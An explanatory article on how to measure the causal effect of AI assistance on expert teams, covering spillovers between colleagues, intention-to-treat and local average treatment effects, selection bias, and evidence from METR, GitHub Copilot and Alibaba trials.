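# Measuring the causal effect of AI assistance in expert teams

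## What does it mean for AI assistance to improve an expert team's work?

Uplift is the change that access to an AI system causes in human performance. It can be positive, zero or negative. Researchers study it in software engineering, law, medicine and customer service, where people hope AI will make workers more productive, and in biology and cybersecurity, where they fear it will make attacks easier. They mainly use human uplift studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models, describes such a study as a comparison between people's performance with an AI model and their performance with the tools they already have, such as internet search. But much expert work happens in teams, where uplift is harder to measure because colleagues share what they know and hand work to one another.

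Suppose a company has two teams of software engineers. In January, one team starts using an AI coding assistant and the other does not. By summer, the first team finishes 30 projects a quarter and the second finishes 20. How much of that difference comes from the assistant?

The assistant may account for none of the first team's lead. The engineers who wanted it may have been the stronger engineers all along. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a similar selection problem in its own trials. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, as the trial required, so the study was missing the people who expected the most from AI. The first team may also have had a better mix of people, say two senior engineers where the other had one, and would then have come out ahead with any tools. Or it may have improved between January and summer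 because its members got to know the code and each other.

Real cases are also hard to interpret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its average contributor merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what this meant for a single researcher's output. The increase in code could overstate the gain, since AI may use more lines to do the same job and engineers may now write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. The average also depends on who counts as a contributor. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so the figure would change if salespeople started coding or occasional coders stopped. Kwa thought the definition of a contributor was unlikely to matter much, and estimated a gain of about 2.5 times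 from coding agents alone. But that estimate depends on an economic model of how researchers divide their time, because we can't observe what Anthropic would have produced without AI.

### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians describe the missing comparison with potential outcomes, an idea that *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) traces to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. A potential outcome is the result a person or team would have under a given assignment of AI access, whether or not anyone observes it. In the simplest version, each engineer has two: Y(1), the output with the assistant, and Y(0), the output without it. The assistant's effect on that engineer is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference directly, because in any one quarter the engineer either has the assistant or does not.

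Researchers can estimate the average effect of AI over many people. Suppose a coin flip decides who gets the assistant. Strong engineers, fast learners and people with good colleagues then land in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and the group without AI shows what the other group would have done without it. The coin flip removes selection bias, the part of the difference between users and non-users that would exist without AI. It also keeps improvement over time from being mistaken for an effect of AI, as long as the researchers measure both groups over the same months.

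Researchers can randomly assign who is offered AI, but they can't make people use it. If 100 engineers receive a licence and only 60 ever open the program, comparing all 100 with the control group gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of the offer, whether or not people take it up. Dropping the 40 who never opened it would reintroduce selection bias, because they are unlikely to be a random 40. Researchers who want the effect of use itself can estimate the local average treatment effect, which is the effect among people who use AI because they were offered it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting both, and treats the intention-to-treat effect as the right one for decisions about large-scale deployment, where take-up will vary.

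Giving each engineer just two potential outcomes assumes that an engineer's output depends only on that engineer's own access to AI. The equivalent assumption is easy to accept in a trial of a blood-pressure pill, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient. Statisticians call it interference when one person's access changes another person's outcome.

### Why teamwork breaks the assumption

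An engineer with an AI assistant may answer a colleague's question sooner or pass on a useful script. The engineer may also send that colleague twice as much code to review. Either way, the colleague's output changes even though the colleague has no AI.

People who run uplift studies regularly find that AI affects the control group too. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running such studies, distinguishes two easily confused forms of this problem. Contamination occurs when members of the control group break the rules and use AI themselves. Spillover occurs when AI influences them indirectly, through conversation, shared strategies or collaboration. A locked-down laptop may prevent contamination, but spillover comes from people working together, so a study that suppressed it would no longer be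 a study of a team.

If interference is possible, each person in a study of N people could have a different outcome under each of the 2^N ways to assign access. With ten people, that is 1,024 potential outcomes per person. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) concludes that nobody can learn about causal effects in this setting without further assumptions.

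Two assumptions greatly reduce the number of potential outcomes to consider. The first is that spillovers stay inside the team. The second, which *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) attributes to Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran, is that only the number of people with access matters, not which people they are. For a member of a ten-person team, the second assumption cuts the potential outcomes from 1,024 to 20, because the member either has AI or doesn't, and anywhere from zero to nine colleagues have it. But this assumption fits expert teams badly. If one senior scientist checks everybody's results, it surely matters whether the person with the assistant is that scientist or the newest recruit.

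### A team of two

A two-person example is enough to show what goes wrong. A and B are equally skilled, and each produces 10 units of work a week without AI. The table gives their output under different assignments in two imaginary workplaces. In the first, A's assistant also helps B a little. In the second, it creates work for B, who has to check the extra material A produces.

| Who has AI | Helpful spillover: A | Helpful spillover: B | Harmful spillover: A | Harmful spillover: B |
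|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 14 | 11 | 14 | 9 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 |

If only A has AI in the helpful workplace, a manager who compares A's 14 units with the other's 11 concludes that AI adds 3 units.

The direct effect is the effect of a person's own AI access, with colleagues' access held fixed. For A it is 14 − 10 = 4. The spillover effect is the effect of colleagues' access on a person, with that person's own access held fixed. For B it is 11 − 10 = 1. The full-adoption effect is the difference between everyone on the team having AI and nobody having it, which is 15 − 10 = 5 per person. These definitions follow Hudgens and Halloran's, which *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) explains in words. The labels vary by author.

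So the manager's 3 matches neither the direct effect nor the full-adoption effect. It is too low because B gained from A's assistant, and the comparison subtracts that gain from the estimated effect of AI.

In the harmful workplace, the comparison instead overstates the effect of AI. The direct effect on A is still 4, but B's drop to 9 widens the gap between them, so the manager sees 14 against 9 and concludes that AI adds 5. The full-adoption effect is only 12 − 10 = 2. A manager who trusted this comparison in both workplaces would prefer the one where AI adds 2 per person to the one where it adds 5.

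Random assignment removes selection bias but doesn't fix the comparison. If we recruited a thousand such pairs and flipped a coin in each to decide which member gets AI, the average difference would still be 3 in the first workplace and 5 in the second (assuming that A and B are interchangeable). A larger sample would only make the estimates of those same differences more precise.

Flipping a separate coin for every person gives a different answer again, because some pairs then have two assistants and some have none. In the helpful workplace, people with AI now average 14.5 and people without it 10.5, so the direct effect is 4. In the harmful workplace, the averages are 13 and 9.5, so the direct effect is 3.5. This is the average of two effects, since a person's own access adds 4 when the colleague has no AI (14 − 10) but 3 when the colleague has it (12 − 9). *Average Direct and Indirect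 Causal Effects under Interference* notes that, under interference, there is no longer "a single obvious average effect" to estimate. Its main theorem shows that when a separate coin decides each person's access, the average direct effect and the average indirect effect always add up to the total effect of a policy. In the harmful workplace, the indirect effect, or spillover, averages −1.5, since a colleague's assistant takes 1 unit from a person without AI and 2 from a person with it. Adding 3.5 and −1.5 gives 2, the full-adoption effect.

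Without interference, the spillover effect would be zero and the direct effect would equal the full-adoption effect, so these distinctions wouldn't matter. When there is interference, the direct and full-adoption effects can differ, so researchers have to choose their estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, before they choose a design. In the simulations in *A systematic investigation of classical causal inference strategies under mis-specification* (2018), the designs that best estimated the total effect were far from the best for the direct effect.

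### The dispute over the word "uplift"

A reported "uplift" could be any of these quantities, and the word is used for several others too. *Principles and Guidelines* collected the conflicting definitions. RAND, the research institute, applies the word to any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute connected it with bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic used it similarly, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not define how to measure it. OpenAI seldom used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, not an improvement in human performance. In marketing, "uplift modelling" means predicting which individuals will respond to a treatment.

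Some researchers would rather not use the word "uplift", because it suggests an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers the economists' term "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction. Paskov and colleagues keep "human uplift study" because the field has settled on it, but call it a misnomer, since not every study finds a gain. In METR's trial of early 2025, for instance, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI. The complaint is fair, but "treatment effect" leaves just as many questions open about whose performance changed, and compared with what.

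Even people who agree to measure productivity can mean different things by it. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pieces of code at an hour each. If AI halves the time each piece of code takes, the same work takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. But the engineer still spends four hours on code, and so writes eight pieces. Together with the four documents, these would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The value of the work rises by somewhere between the two, depending on how well extra code substitutes for extra documents.

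The gap widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. If a piece of code once took five hours to write and now takes one, the same method gives a speedup of 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, while value rises by 124% under METR's assumptions. People shift towards tasks that AI has made faster, including some they would otherwise never have thought worth doing. This probably explains part of the difference between speed and value that METR (2026) found in its early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. Their median estimate of the speedup from AI was 3 times, while their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Both are self-reports, and METR warns that people tend to overestimate.

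### Which effect answers which question

A manager deciding whether to buy AI for a whole team needs the full-adoption effect, measured on the value of what the team produces. The manager can buy licences but can't make people use them, so the relevant effect is the intention-to-treat effect for teams, which compares the output of all members in teams offered AI with that in teams not offered it. A manager buying licences one at a time needs to know the effect of each additional licence. In the harmful workplace above, the first licence raises the team's total from 20 to 23 and the second only from 23 to 24. If a licence costs as much as 2 units of work, the manager should buy only one. In the helpful workplace, each licence adds 5, so the manager should buy both. A's direct effect is 4 in both workplaces, so a study that reported only that effect would miss this difference.

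The manager also has to ask what AI is replacing. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants arrived. Comparing an assistant with a bare text editor doesn't measure what a company gains over the tools it already pays for.

Forecasters instead want to know how much AI is speeding up AI research itself, and even a perfect estimate of its effect on one team is only one input to that answer. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's technical staff estimated their "productivity uplift" at around four times, compared with having no AI. The company nevertheless estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than two times, partly because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale.

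*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists several things the staff could have meant by "four times". AI might be worth as much as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. It might be worth as much as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful. Or last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI, which may be true even if much of that work was hardly worth doing. The essay treats the first meaning as the one that matters for forecasting, and its guess is that the true figure is closer to 1.55 than to 4.

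The essay then shows why making labour four times faster would speed up AI progress by a smaller factor. It assumes that the pace of research on algorithms is labour speed to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, labour that is four times faster makes this research about 2.15 times faster. If better algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, overall progress is about 1.75 times faster. The exponents are guesses, and the essay gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the labour exponent, which would put the overall speed-up between about 1.3 and 2.1. On the essay's central figures, progress would double once labour was a little over five times faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff had reported. A disagreement that large is hard to settle while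 nobody outside the company knows what the staff were asked in the survey.

A biosecurity regulator cares less about averages than about whether a model would let people do serious harm that they could not otherwise do, so the comparison has to be with what is already public. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define uplift as how much a model increases a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, compared with public tools alone. They also want researchers to fix in advance who counts as a non-expert, what scale of attack is in scope (at least 100 casualties, in their study) and how large an increase counts as "material".

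The people in question may well be a team. Anthropic has one threshold for models that significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could give a well-resourced team help it would otherwise need from a world-leading specialist. The full-adoption effect is again the relevant one for such a group, since every member would be free to use the model. A trial of people working alone would not measure what they gain or lose by working together.

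Some of what laboratories call uplift in this area is an expert rating rather than a measured difference between two conditions. Anthropic had experts rate the uplift from its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Such ratings are useful for judging the quality of the help, but they do not show how the same people would have done without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The AI-alone score is useful because, if it matches the combined score, the human's level of skill no longer limits the result much.

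Regulators also have to think about people who have not yet learned to use the model well. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies don't distinguish between how good people are at using AI for a task now and how good they will be after a few years of practice. A trial measures people's current skill, but a decision to release a model depends heavily on their future skill, especially if anyone can download and keep the model.

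## How much of the apparent gain comes from who uses AI, and on which tasks?

A short formula separates AI's effect from selection bias. Let U₁ be the average output of AI users, U₀ the average the same people would have had without AI, and N₀ the average output of non-users. Adding and subtracting U₀ splits the observed gap into two parts:

U₁ − N₀ = (U₁ − U₀) + (U₀ − N₀)

The first bracket is AI's effect on the people who use it. The second is selection bias.

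Suppose a company has 100 engineers. Half are strong and finish 12 tasks a month without AI, and the other half finish 8. An assistant adds one task a month for anyone who uses it. The first to adopt it are 40 strong engineers and 10 weaker ones. They would have averaged 11.2 tasks without it and now average 12.2, while the non-users average 8.8. The gap between users and non-users is 3.4 tasks, of which AI accounts for 1 and selection bias for 2.4.

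If 40 weaker engineers and 10 strong ones adopt first, the users average 9.8 tasks a month and the non-users 11.2, so the same assistant now appears to lower users' output by an average of 1.4 tasks. Weaker workers do sometimes use AI more. In a trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that the customer-service agents with the lowest earlier ratings used AI in 39% of their chats, and those with the highest in 18%.

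Comparing each person's output at different times removes the effect of lasting differences in skill between people. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) makes this comparison using 43 weeks of data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In the weeks when engineers used Copilot most, they completed 40.5% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review) than in weeks when they didn't use it, after adjustment for time spent coding and browsing.

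But people also choose when to use AI. An engineer may turn to Copilot in unusually productive weeks, or in weeks full of work that suits it. Heilman and colleagues tested several such explanations. Use of Microsoft's AI tools in Word, Teams and similar programs barely predicted pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI in a given week probably doesn't explain the apparent gain.

Other results make it less clear that Copilot caused the gain. Weeks with only 1 to 41 Copilot interactions, counting every suggestion and prompt, already had 21% more pull requests, which seems a lot for so little help. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in high-use weeks. Heilman and colleagues took this as evidence that engineers weren't just writing more code by reviewing less, but we would also expect it if high-use weeks were ones when engineers were getting more done anyway. A randomised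 trial could settle the matter, but they considered one impractical because Copilot was already so widespread at Microsoft. Taking it away would measure the effect of losing a familiar tool.

### Randomising tasks instead of people

METR avoided both kinds of selection by randomizing which tasks each developer could use AI for. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real bugs and features to work on in large open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI for it, so they couldn't reserve the easy tasks for one condition.

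The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The raw gap was 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be somewhat harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

This is an intention-to-treat effect, since the developers were free to ignore AI on any task. If they had known when AI would slow them down, permission to use it should not have made them slower. But they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Becker and colleagues suggest that this optimism led the developers to overuse AI.

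The trial is now a historical result about early-2025 tools, used by people who knew their projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed these people most on the kinds of task they knew best. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks and people that enter a trial, but the trial can't measure AI's effect on those that stay out, and this limit became more serious as AI improved.

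### Missing people and missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the returning developers' time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR believes AI was probably helping developers more than this, and considers the estimates unreliable because of which developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

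If the developers who refused to work without AI were the ones who gained most from it, their absence makes the average gain look too small. But this depends on whether they were roughly right about how much AI would help them, and the developers in the first trial had also expected large gains.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

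A trial can understate the average gain from AI if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose AI cuts the time by 10% on four-fifths of tasks and by 60% on the other fifth, and all tasks carry equal weight. The true average gain is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. If developers withhold every task in the second group, the trial finds 10%, which is correct for the tasks they submitted but not for their work as a whole. If only 40% of developers withhold those tasks and submit tasks from the first group instead, the trial finds 16%. METR similarly notes that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks in its own data, which limits the bias.

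Uncompleted tasks cause a different problem, because developers abandon them after the coin flip. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest tasks, the no-AI group keeps only the shorter ones, so its average time and the gain from AI both look too low. Abandoning short but tedious tasks would have the opposite effect.

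Lower pay probably made the refusals more common. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. A developer who is reluctant to work without AI is more likely to agree to it for $150 than for $50. The pay cut may also have driven away highly paid experts who gain little from AI, which would bias the estimate upwards. METR thinks selection increased mainly because developers expected more from AI, with pay contributing. The change in pay makes it harder to treat the difference between the two trials as a measure of AI's progress.

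Time had also become harder to record, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran and weren't sure how many hours to count. If they counted the waiting time, they overstated how long the AI tasks took.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of how large the bias from missing tasks might be. TFD estimated that, across all the data, AI made tasks 6% faster. The figure was 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. Developers may therefore have been partly able to predict where AI would save time, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks had larger gains. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others, partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty. TFD also adjusted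 for selection and got a rough figure of 20%. This adjustment assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and used the developer with the largest estimated gain as a guide to the missing developers. The 20% figure therefore describes a deliberately high scenario and is not an estimate of the true effect.

METR has considered giving every developer the same fixed tasks, which would prevent them from withholding any. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. Developers would then have less reason to withhold individual tasks but more reason to refuse to take part, since half of them would have to give up AI entirely.

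### From the effect of an offer to the effect of use

To get from the intention-to-treat effect to the effect of use, divide people into those who use AI only if they are offered it, those who never use it, and those who use it regardless. The offer changes nothing for people who would never use AI or would always use it, so their contribution to its effect is zero. This means that

effect of the offer = share who use AI because of the offer × average effect on those people

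That share is simply the difference in use between the two groups. Dividing by it gives the local average treatment effect:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ difference in use

If people offered AI finish 11.2 tasks a month and people not offered it finish 10, the offer adds 1.2 tasks a month. If 60% of the first group and nobody in the second uses AI, the effect of using it is 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2 tasks a month.

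This calculation needs several assumptions. The offer must be random, must increase AI use overall, and must not lead anyone to use AI less. It must also affect each person's output only through their own use of AI. An encouraging email that made its recipients work harder would break this last assumption, as would spillovers between colleagues.

Suppose the company makes the offer to whole teams. Again 60% of people use AI and gain 2 tasks each, but their colleagues who don't use it gain half a task because they get quicker answers. The offer now adds an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4 tasks per person, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.33. This is more than the 2 tasks each user gained because it includes their colleagues' gains. If the colleagues instead lose half a task to extra checking, the estimate falls to 1.67. When a company randomises individuals within teams, colleagues in the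 control group can also gain or lose, which distorts the comparison further.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to three trials of GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it mainly completed code as people typed. The trials covered 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The combined estimate is that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10 points, so the data are compatible with increases from about 6% to 46%.

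The offer had a much smaller effect than use, because many people ignored it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot had signed up after two weeks, and the company sent reminders months later. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues estimate that over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, offering licences raised pull requests by 3.9% and using Copilot raised them by 22.2%, though neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that average use differed by only about 18 percentage points between those offered Copilot and those not, even though 44% had adopted it by the end of that period.

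Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect from how people's output changed after they adopted Copilot, without using the random offer. The table compares the two methods.

| Company | Change in pull requests after adoption | Effect of use, from the random offer | Standard error of the effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +8% | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | +53% | +18% | 19 points |
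| Unnamed manufacturer | +2% | +54% | 43 points |

The simpler method gives a lower figure at Microsoft and a much higher one at Accenture. If selection bias is the reason, it ran in opposite directions at the two companies, so the same correction would not have fixed both. But the standard errors are large enough that chance could explain much of the difference. The methods also average over different people, since the random offer can be used to estimate the effect only on those who used AI because of it.

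The people an email persuades to adopt the tool may be unusual. Cui and colleagues point out that they might mainly be those with the most to gain, such as junior developers who still read every message, or people who write little code and gain less. At Microsoft, 82% of developers with shorter tenure eventually adopted Copilot, compared with 72% of those with longer tenure. The average gain among such adopters is a poor guide to what the most senior person on a team would gain.

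Spillovers are a concern here too. Microsoft requires at least one colleague to approve each pull request, so a developer who submits a quarter more pull requests gives colleagues more to review. Some of those colleagues were in the control group, because Microsoft randomised 616 of its developers individually and the rest by team. If the extra reviewing slowed them down, the estimated benefit of Copilot is too high.

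### Who gains at Alibaba

Spillovers are less of a worry in the Alibaba trial because the customer-service agents worked independently and mostly from home. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a random half of 5,940 agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a possible solution. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year.

Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and raised ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. It had no detectable effect on how many customers came back within three days with the same problem. Access raised the share of chats in which agents used AI suggestions by 22.8 percentage points. Dividing the ratings gain by this increase gives 0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.184 points, the estimated effect of going from using AI in no chats to using it in all of them.

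Ni and colleagues checked whether access mattered apart from use by looking at agents who had the assistant but never used it. Relative to the control group, these agents did not get faster at identifying problems, which supports the result on speed. The check is less convincing for ratings, which rose by an estimated 0.039 points among these agents, almost the same as the 0.042 for everyone with access. With a standard error of 0.030, the estimate is compatible with no effect, but also with access having its full effect on agents who never used the assistant.

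Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the trial.

| Earlier rating | Share of chats using AI | Average rating before, with AI access later | Average rating during the trial, with AI access | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 25% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 22% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
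| Fourth fifth | 18% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 18% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

On these figures, AI helps the weakest agents a great deal and harms the best ones, but the size of both effects is doubtful because of regression to the mean. Customers rate only about 15% of chats, so some agents are in the lowest fifth partly through bad luck, and their ratings would tend to rise the next month even without AI. Likewise, the ratings of lucky agents in the highest fifth would tend to fall.

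The estimated effect for the lowest fifth, 0.81 points, is as large as the entire rise in their ratings, so none of the rise is attributed to recovery that would have happened without AI. The regression that Ni and colleagues describe includes no separate time trend for each fifth, so it may count some of that recovery as an effect of AI. Limiting the comparison to low-rated agents, with and without AI, would avoid this.

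Other evidence suggests that AI disrupted the best agents' work. Ni and colleagues estimated that using AI made these agents 9% slower to respond and increased the time they spent away in other chats by 27%, although the second estimate is only weakly significant. The agents' customers also came back slightly more often with the same problem. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation for these results, because Ni and colleagues didn't sort agents by these measures. Some harm to the best agents is therefore plausible, but they were the best of a group of beginners, so we can't infer from the trial how the assistant would affect people with ten years' experience.

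### Bounds for missing participants

When people drop out after randomisation, researchers can calculate how much the missing results could change the estimate. Suppose a trial has 100 tasks in each group and counts how many are finished within a day. The AI group reports results for all 100 tasks, and 70 were finished in time. The group without AI reports results for only 80, of which 48, or 60%, were finished in time. The apparent gain from AI is 10 percentage points.

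If all 20 missing tasks were successes, the no-AI rate would be 68% and the gain 2 points. If none were, the rate would be 48% and the gain 22 points. The true difference for these tasks must therefore lie between 2 and 22 points, whatever the reason people dropped out. The width of this range is the sum of the two groups' missing shares, multiplied by the range of possible outcomes. With 40 missing tasks and the same 60% success rate among the rest, the bounds would be −6 and +34 points, and the trial could no longer show that AI helped.

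These worst-case bounds are too wide to be very useful for completion times, because an abandoned task could have taken almost any length of time. Researchers can get narrower bounds if they assume that losing AI never makes people less likely to abandon a task. The AI group's completed tasks then include some that people would have abandoned without AI, but nobody knows which.

Suppose five tasks in the AI group take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours, while people in the no-AI group finish only four of their five tasks, in an average of 5 hours. One-fifth of the no-AI results are missing, so the researchers remove one-fifth of the AI results. Removing the slowest task leaves an average of 2.5 hours, and removing the fastest leaves 4.75. AI therefore saves an average of between 0.25 and 2.5 hours on tasks that people would finish with or without it. The bounds don't cover tasks that people would finish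 only with AI, where it may help most.

Becker and colleagues made a similar check in METR's first trial. For 27 tasks, nobody had reviewed the code by the end of the study, so the time needed for later corrections was missing. They assumed an hour of corrections for each of these tasks in one group and none in the other, then did the reverse. An hour is extreme, since such corrections averaged 9 minutes without AI and 15 with it. The estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%, so the missing times could hardly have produced the slowdown.

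Worst-case bounds are much wider when many people leave a trial. Accenture abandoned an earlier Copilot trial after it laid off 42% of the participants. For a yes-or-no outcome, the bounds would span 84 percentage points. These bounds are too wide if the layoffs had nothing to do with Copilot, and Cui and colleagues found that the layoffs affected both groups about equally. Among the 204 developers who remained, the estimated effect of Copilot on pull requests was −39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Adding this trial to the other three lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

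Bounds for dropouts can't account for people who never enrol or tasks that nobody submits, unless researchers know how many there are. In the earlier example, a trial that found a 10% gain could be missing one-fifth of all tasks. If AI saves between 0% and 90% of the time on those, the true average saving is between 8% and 26%. Without a record of the withheld tasks, researchers would have to guess the one-fifth share used in this calculation.

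### What people's own estimates can show

Surveys cost far less than trials and can reach people who refuse to join one. But a worker who reports saving five hours a week has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, a potential outcome that nobody observed.

The developers in METR's first trial predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6 both with and without AI. But they misjudged AI's effect on those times, and so did outside experts. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%.

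People can also underestimate how much AI helps. In the trial described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), developers using GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time to complete a programming exercise, but participants estimated on average that it raised productivity by only 35%. The comparison is rough because that average includes the control group, who hadn't used Copilot in the trial, and because at least 25 of the 95 developers didn't finish. Still, the error is in the opposite direction from the one METR found, so researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

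Alibaba surveyed its agents five months after its trial. Of those with the highest performance rank, 61% agreed that AI suggestions improved the quality of their service, although the trial had found that ratings fell among the best agents. The two groups don't match exactly, and the assistant may have improved in the meantime. But a manager can't determine whether quality rose from agents' opinions, even if most of them sincerely believe it did.

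Self-reports are more useful for finding out what people do and want. In METR's first trial, 69% of developers kept using Cursor after the study ended, and some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have valued that ease even though AI didn't make them faster. METR also learned which tasks were missing from its second trial by asking developers what they had held back.

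## Why do similarities between teammates not show that they influence each other?

Engineers on the same team often use the same AI tools and get similar amounts of work done. They may be influencing each other, in which case AI changes the output of people who never use it. But teammates can also be similar without influencing each other, and the economist Charles Manski showed in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) how hard it is to distinguish these two cases.

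Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, gives three possible reasons why members of a group behave alike. They may respond to each other's behaviour (an endogenous interaction). For example, an engineer may work faster because AI has sped up their teammates and they don't want to be the slowest. They may also respond to each other's characteristics (a contextual interaction). An engineer may get quicker answers from teammates who have an AI licence, regardless of how much work those teammates finish themselves. Or they may behave alike without influencing each other, because they share circumstances or were grouped together when already alike (correlated effects). A team's code may suit AI, or a company may have put its AI enthusiasts on one team.

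The distinction matters because only endogenous interactions produce feedback. Manski's example is a school that tutors some of its students. If students do better when their classmates do better, the tutored students' progress helps the others, whose progress then helps the tutored students further. If students respond only to their classmates' family backgrounds, or just share a good teacher, tutoring some of them does not help the others.

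### The reflection problem

Suppose that a worker's output depends on the worker's own AI access, on the team's saturation (the share of its members who have access) and on the team's average output:

Y = a + bA + cS + dM + u

Y is the worker's output. A is 1 for a worker with AI and 0 for a worker without it, S is the team's saturation, and M is its average output. The number b is the effect of the worker's own access, c is the influence of the team's access, and d is the influence of the team's output. The term u is everything else about the worker. We assume for now that u averages zero in every team, which rules out shared circumstances and sorting.

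To find the team's average output, average both sides over its members. The average of A is S, and u disappears:

M = a + bS + cS + dM

Moving dM to the left and dividing by 1 − d gives

M = [a + (b + c)S] ÷ (1 − d)

(This needs d to be less than 1, since otherwise each gain would set off an equal or larger one without end.) The team's average output therefore depends only on its saturation. Someone who knows S learns nothing new from M, so the data can't show which of the two is influencing the worker. Putting the solution for M back into the first equation makes this explicit:

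Y = a/(1 − d) + bA + [(c + bd)/(1 − d)]S + u

Data on access and output can reveal three numbers: the constant, b, and the combined number in square brackets. But the model has four unknowns, and many pairs of c and d give the same combined number.

Suppose the data show that workers without AI produce 10 + 2S units and workers with it produce 12 + 2S. In a team where half the members have AI, they produce 11 and 13 units respectively. The constant is 10, b is 2 and the combined number is 2. The 2S could come from the team's access to AI, with c = 2 and d = 0, or equally from the team's output, with c = 0, d = 0.5 and a = 5. If we drop the assumption about u, teammates may not influence each other at all. Teams with more AI may instead have easier projects, which add 2S units to everyone's output.

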